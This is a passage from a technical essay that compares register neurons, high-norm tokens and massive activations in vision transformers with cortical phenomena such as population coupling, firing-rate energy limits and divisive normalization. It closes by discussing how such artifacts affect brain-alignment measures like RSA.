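This benefit depends on the untuned neuron's activity varying from moment to moment. Holding that activity at its average would remove the correlation, and with it the benefit. In OpenCLIP, however, a fixed key and value in each head can replace the high-norm tokens without any loss of ImageNet accuracy. An untuned neuron of this kind is therefore a poor model of an attention bias.

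*Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* reports that weakly tuned neurons in V1 and parietal cortex contribute to a precise population code for the overall direction of motion. The code was almost as good when the analysis included only half of the nominally untuned neurons. The paper treats such neurons as essential, but this result could also mean they are largely redundant. Leaving all of them out would test this more clearly.

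### Choristers and soloists

A closer candidate is a type of neuron that researchers define by its relation to other neurons instead of by a preferred feature. Population coupling measures how closely a neuron's activity follows the total activity around it. In its normalized form, it is the correlation over time between the neuron's smoothed firing rate $f_i$ and the summed rate of its neighbours:

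$$c_i = \mathrm{corr}\Big(f_i(t),\ \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(t)\Big).$$

Strongly coupled neurons are known as choristers and weakly coupled ones as soloists, although most neurons fall somewhere between the two.

Choristers share some properties with register neurons. According to *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate*, V1 neurons with stronger coupling had higher spontaneous firing rates, but responded less to visual stimuli and had weaker preferences for particular orientations. Early recordings in mice and monkeys also suggested that a neuron's coupling stays the same whatever the stimulus, much as the same few MLP neurons act as register neurons in every image.

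Doost, van Kempen and colleagues (2026), in *Population Coupling of V1 and V4 Neurons*, tested how stable this coupling is. They recorded from V1 and V4, a higher visual area, while two macaques watched three coloured gratings and waited for one of them to dim. A neuron's coupling before the gratings appeared was a good predictor of its coupling while they were on screen. But coupling fell in both areas when the animal attended to the neuron's receptive field, and some neurons behaved as soloists in one condition and choristers in another. The study included only single neurons that fired at least five spikes per second in some part of the task, so quieter neurons may behave differently.

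Unlike choristers, which fire when the neurons around them fire, register neurons are very active at patches where most of the layer's other neurons are close to zero. If someone computed population coupling across the positions of an image, register neurons would probably be soloists, or even negatively coupled.

These recordings also don't show what choristers do. Jiang and colleagues established the role of register neurons by moving the neurons' activity to other patches. A comparable experiment in cortex would have to change only the choristers' activity and measure the effect on the rest of the population.

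### A code for background

In *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues describe artificial units that seem to signal the absence of useful features. They studied a ViT-B/16 transformer trained on ImageNet, the same design trained as a CLIP model, a compact transformer that starts with convolutions, and ConvNext, a convolutional network without attention. For each position and layer, they computed the kurtosis of the vector, which is high when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

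Vectors with very high kurtosis appeared abruptly at background positions at an intermediate depth. Their pattern was almost the same in every image. The average correlation between the sparsest vectors of two images was 0.996 in CLIP, 0.979 in the compact transformer and 0.927 in the ViT trained on ImageNet. Robinson and colleagues call this pattern a null code because it appears at positions that do little to identify the main object.

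In transformers, the null code and the high-norm tokens are probably the same phenomenon. The sparsest vectors in CLIP also had the largest norms, and Robinson and colleagues describe Darcet and colleagues' results as complementary to their own. Robinson and colleagues also found a few MLP output vectors in CLIP closely aligned with the null code, as one would expect of register neurons. The query and key weights were more closely aligned with the null code than the value weights were, which fits the idea that high-norm tokens influence where attention goes more than what information it transfers.

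ConvNext has a null code even though it has no attention heads. Such a code therefore doesn't require attention, and in ConvNext it can't be an attention sink. The code was mostly confined to one channel, emerged around block 9 of the 27 in the network's longest stage, and seemed to cover every background position.

Robinson and colleagues therefore suggest that the null code could instead act as a mask. LayerNorm shrinks a token's other coordinates when one is very large, which would keep background features from influencing the next block. They illustrate this with an image in CLIP. The idea seems better suited to ConvNext, which also uses LayerNorm, because a mask is most useful if it covers the whole background. In CLIP's ViT-L, Lu and colleagues counted only two or three tokens with extreme norms among 256 patches, which would leave most of the background unmasked. Robinson and colleagues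 also judged by eye which regions were uninformative, and they did not test whether removing the code changed performance.

They do not propose that cortex has a null code. They mention brains only to warn researchers who compare networks with brain recordings. In most layers after the null code appears, it closely matches the main direction of variation among the feature vectors, so it will influence any comparison based on the geometry of those vectors.

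Measurements of average activity give little sign of a null code in cortex. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) mentions unpublished recordings from 230 neurons in V1 and V2 of lightly anaesthetized macaques, which fired only three spikes per second on average under uniform illumination. Glucose consumption in human visual cortex also rises by about 50% from darkness or closed eyes to rich flicker. On average, visual cortex is therefore less active when there is little to see. However, these averages could easily miss a few very active neurons, and in vision transformers, too, most MLP neurons are close to zero at a high-norm patch.

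Cortex may also use inactivity as a signal. *Stimulus encoding by specific inactivation of cortical neurons* describes groups of neurons in mice that become active for a particular orientation, each paired with a group that becomes inactive. The active groups were mixed, with an average of 41% of their neurons preferring that orientation and 13% having no significant tuning. The inactive groups are almost the reverse of a null code, which is active where features are missing, because they become inactive when a feature is present.

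### How far can one neuron stand out?

Most neurons in cortex fire slowly and a few fire very fast. Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014), in *The log-dynamic brain*, argue that the firing rates of individual neurons, like many other properties of the brain, have strongly skewed distributions that are usually lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

Lennie estimated the average firing rate from the brain's energy supply. A single spike in human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the main energy carrier in cells, and about half of this goes to the currents that the spike causes in other neurons. He took the energy that cortex gets from glucose, subtracted what it uses for purposes other than spikes, and found that the remainder could support only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. Assumptions chosen to lower the estimated energy per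 spike raised this rate to 0.94. In monkeys performing tasks, single neurons can briefly reach 100 spikes per second.

The table compares these rates with the values Sun and colleagues measured in language models and the token norms Wang and colleagues measured in DINOv2's ViT-g.

| Quantity | Typical value | Large value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate in LLaMA2-7B | 0.2 (median) | 2,622 | 13,000 |
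| Coordinate in Mixtral-8x7B | 0.3 (median) | 7,100 | 24,000 |
| Token norm in ViT-g | 57.6 (average of normal tokens) | 434 (average of high-norm tokens) | 7.5 |
| Firing rate in cortex, spikes per second | 0.16 (estimated average) | 100, briefly | 625 |

The cortical ratio falls short of the factor of about 1,000 in Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation, but their definition uses the median, which is lower than the average in a right-skewed distribution. If firing rates were lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, an average of 0.16 spikes per second would imply a median of about 0.097. A neuron would then need to fire about 97 times per second to reach 1,000 times the median, which is just possible. Over a window as short as 200 milliseconds, the ratio is undefined, because most neurons don't fire and the median is zero.

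The ratio alone therefore does not show whether cortex has anything like massive activations. The shape of the distribution is more informative. In ViT-g, the high-norm tokens form a separate peak, whereas a lognormal distribution has a single peak and a long tail. Cortical firing rates look more like the token norms of DeiT-III-S, which range continuously from ordinary to very high. But the comparison is loose, because a token's norm combines hundreds of coordinates and a firing rate describes one neuron.

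Massive activations are also nearly constant from image to image. A cortical counterpart would be a small set of neurons that fire very fast, each at nearly the same rate whatever the animal sees. Neurons that fire fast in one situation tend to fire fast in others, but they could keep their rank even if their rates varied a great deal with the image.

Energy use is one reason to expect few such neurons in cortex. A computer storing numbers in a fixed format uses the same memory for 0.2 as for 2,622, but in cortex, ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use over 100 times as much energy as maintaining a neuron's resting state for that time. Lennie calculates that the energy supply allows only one neuron in 312 to be this active at once, even if all the others are silent. In strongly driven visual cortex, he estimates that between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons are active.

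This limit wouldn't rule out a very small group. Sun and colleagues found fewer than four massive activations per image in large CLIP and DINOv2 models, out of roughly 260,000 coordinates. If cortical neurons in the same proportion, one in 65,000, fired constantly at 100 spikes per second, they would use about 1% of the energy available for spikes. A single neuron's firing rate is more strictly limited, because the neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after each spike. With a median of 0.1 spikes per second, matching the ratio in LLaMA2-7B would require more than 1,000 spikes per second, which a neuron could not sustain.

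### Normalization in cortex and in attention

The best match in form is between the attention bias and divisive normalization. In this model of neural responses, each neuron's drive $D_j$ is the strength of its input before it interacts with its neighbours. The response is that drive, raised to a power $n$, divided by a constant plus the pooled drive of a group of neurons:

$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}.$$

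The factor $\gamma$ sets the maximum response, and $\sigma$ determines how strong the pooled drive must be before the neurons respond strongly. If an attention head has an extra key $k'$, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_i) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad b_i = \frac{q_i \cdot k'}{\sqrt{D_h}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual score between their query and key. For a single query, the two formulas are identical if $n$ and $\gamma$ are 1, each drive is the exponential of a score, and $\sigma$ equals $\exp(b_i)$.

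The extra term in both formulas allows all the outputs to be small at once. For example, if ten neurons with $n = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$ each have a drive of 1, each response is 1/110, and the ten add up to 0.09. If every drive is 10, each response is 100/1,100, and they add up to 0.91. If $\sigma$ were zero, the responses would add up to 1 in both cases, as ordinary attention weights do even when no key matches the query.

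The constant $\sigma$ is the same for every stimulus, while $b_i$ depends on the query. An attention head can therefore nearly switch off for a patch of sky and stay active for a patch showing a wheel, even if both tokens have the same scores with all the other tokens. Softmax1, whose extra term is always 1, is the closest match to the fixed $\sigma$ of cortical normalization, but an equivalent bias did not prevent massive activations in GPT-2.

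An attention bias also has a value vector $v'$, which it adds to the head's output, whereas the constant $\sigma$ only reduces the responses. In addition, doubling every drive leaves the relative sizes of the cortical responses unchanged, but doubling every score concentrates attention on the best match.

LayerNorm resembles divisive normalization in a different way. It divides each coordinate of a token by a measure of the coordinates' overall size, so one extreme coordinate can suppress the rest. Under the cortical formula, a strongly driven neuron would also suppress its neighbours, but probably much less. Suppose a pool has 1,000 neurons, 999 with a drive of 5 and one with a drive of 100. With $n = 2$ and a small $\sigma$, the strong neuron reduces the others' responses by about 29%, compared with a pool in which every drive is 5. Under LayerNorm, a coordinate 1,000 times the usual size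 in a ViT-L token reduces the others by about 97%.

Similar formulas do not show that cortex and transformers share a mechanism. Researchers have used divisive normalization to describe responses in the retina, in the olfactory system of invertebrates and in areas of cortex outside vision, so it is not specific to vision. The physical process can also differ. *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity* (Heeger and Zemlianova, 2020) presents a model in which neurons reach the normalized response by influencing one another over time, whereas an attention head computes its weights in a single step.

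The comparison does suggest why cortex may not need massive activations. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, adding a gate to each attention head nearly eliminated sinks and massive activations from a language model. Cortical neurons can already stay nearly silent when their input is weak, so if massive activations are a way to let a head do nothing, cortex has little need for them. This does not rule out cortical neurons that provide a constant signal for some other purpose.

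### Would a model with registers predict cortex better?

Researchers often test how similar a vision model is to the brain by using the model's features to predict brain activity. If registers made a model's processing more like that of cortex, DINOv2 with registers might predict activity in visual cortex better than DINOv2 without them. But several other factors could produce or hide such a difference.

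High-norm tokens have already caused problems for this kind of work. In *Brain Mapping with Dense Features*, Luo, Yeung and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a photo that activate each voxel in higher visual cortex. For each voxel, they trained a linear model to predict its fMRI response from a vision model's summary of the whole image. They then applied the linear model to the features of each patch to map the parts of the photo that should activate the voxel. A high-norm token at a patch of sky could make a voxel seem to respond to sky.

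Luo and colleagues therefore first removed the artifacts by averaging the features of many shifted and mirrored copies of each photo, much as Chen and colleagues later did to train new registers. This raised CLIP's segmentation overlap score on ADE20k from 17.7 to 18.2. The two other models in their comparison already had register tokens. The study shows that artifacts can distort a map of what cortex responds to, but it does not isolate the effect of registers on how well a model predicts cortex. The voxel models were trained on image summaries, so artifacts in individual patches would mainly affect the maps.

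Artifacts could have a much larger effect on methods that use the patch tokens directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how different each pair of images is within the model and within the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. If a researcher joined all 256 patch tokens of ViT-g into one vector per image, and six tokens had a norm of 434 while the other 250 had a norm of 57.6, the six would account for about 58% of the vector's squared length. Two images would look alike mainly because their high-norm tokens were at the same patches. Adding registers would remove this distortion and might raise the RSA score, even if cortex contained nothing like a register.

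Finding no difference between the two models would be equally hard to interpret. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 image and video models, not including DINOv2, with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched short videos. For most brain regions, several very different models scored within the margin of error of the best one. The best scores for predicting brain activity with linear models matched or exceeded those for predicting one person's brain activity from another's. A small effect of registers could easily go unnoticed in such a test.

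Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter criterion. For each brain region $r$, they list its similarity $\mathcal{M}$ to all $N$ regions in another person's brain:

$$\alpha_r = [\,\mathcal{M}(r,1),\ \mathcal{M}(r,2),\ \dots,\ \mathcal{M}(r,N)\,].$$

A model layer that corresponds to V1, for example, should resemble the other regions as much as V1 does. These patterns of similarity between regions were very stable across people, but even the top-scoring models often failed to reproduce them. If registers improved the match on this measure, that would be more convincing than a higher score for one region. However, the measure still compares whole regions, and register neurons are a very small share of a model's neurons.

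In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) show that such scores can miss large differences in how neurons are organized. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and forced the neurons in some of them to specialize in particular digits. The RSA scores for the two kinds of network were nearly the same, at 0.958 and 0.961, but a measure of how the neurons were organized fell from 0.958 to 0.502. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the similarity scores close to their maximum. In OpenCLIP, ten neurons control the high-norm tokens, so two systems could have nearly the same score even if only one of them contained such a group.

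Bertram and colleagues also tested a vision transformer. They treated each coordinate of each token as a neuron and selected 2,000 by maximum activation. In a model with high-norm tokens, this selection would favour the massive activations. A comparison of models with and without registers would need a selection rule that does not depend on activation size.

Adding a register at test time would allow a fairer comparison than using separately trained models, because the weights stay the same and only the location of the high norms changes. If the patch tokens then predicted V1 better, it would probably be because they had regained their local content. If the register helped to predict activity in parts of V1 that received no informative input, this would suggest that the register and those parts of V1 both contain information about the whole scene. The occlusion experiments already show that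 V1 carries such information. Neither result would show that cortex has register neurons.

Finding a cortical register neuron would require recordings from individual cells. Researchers could record from a large part of V1 while an animal views many images, and look for a small group of neurons that fire strongly only where the image is redundant. These neurons should fire at nearly the same rate each time, and in different places for different images. Since each V1 neuron has a fixed receptive field, the group would have to include similar neurons across the map. If stimulating them at one location also suppressed the response to a pattern shown there, they would be good candidates for a counterpart to the register neurons in CLIP, where moving the high norms onto a written word removes most of its influence.
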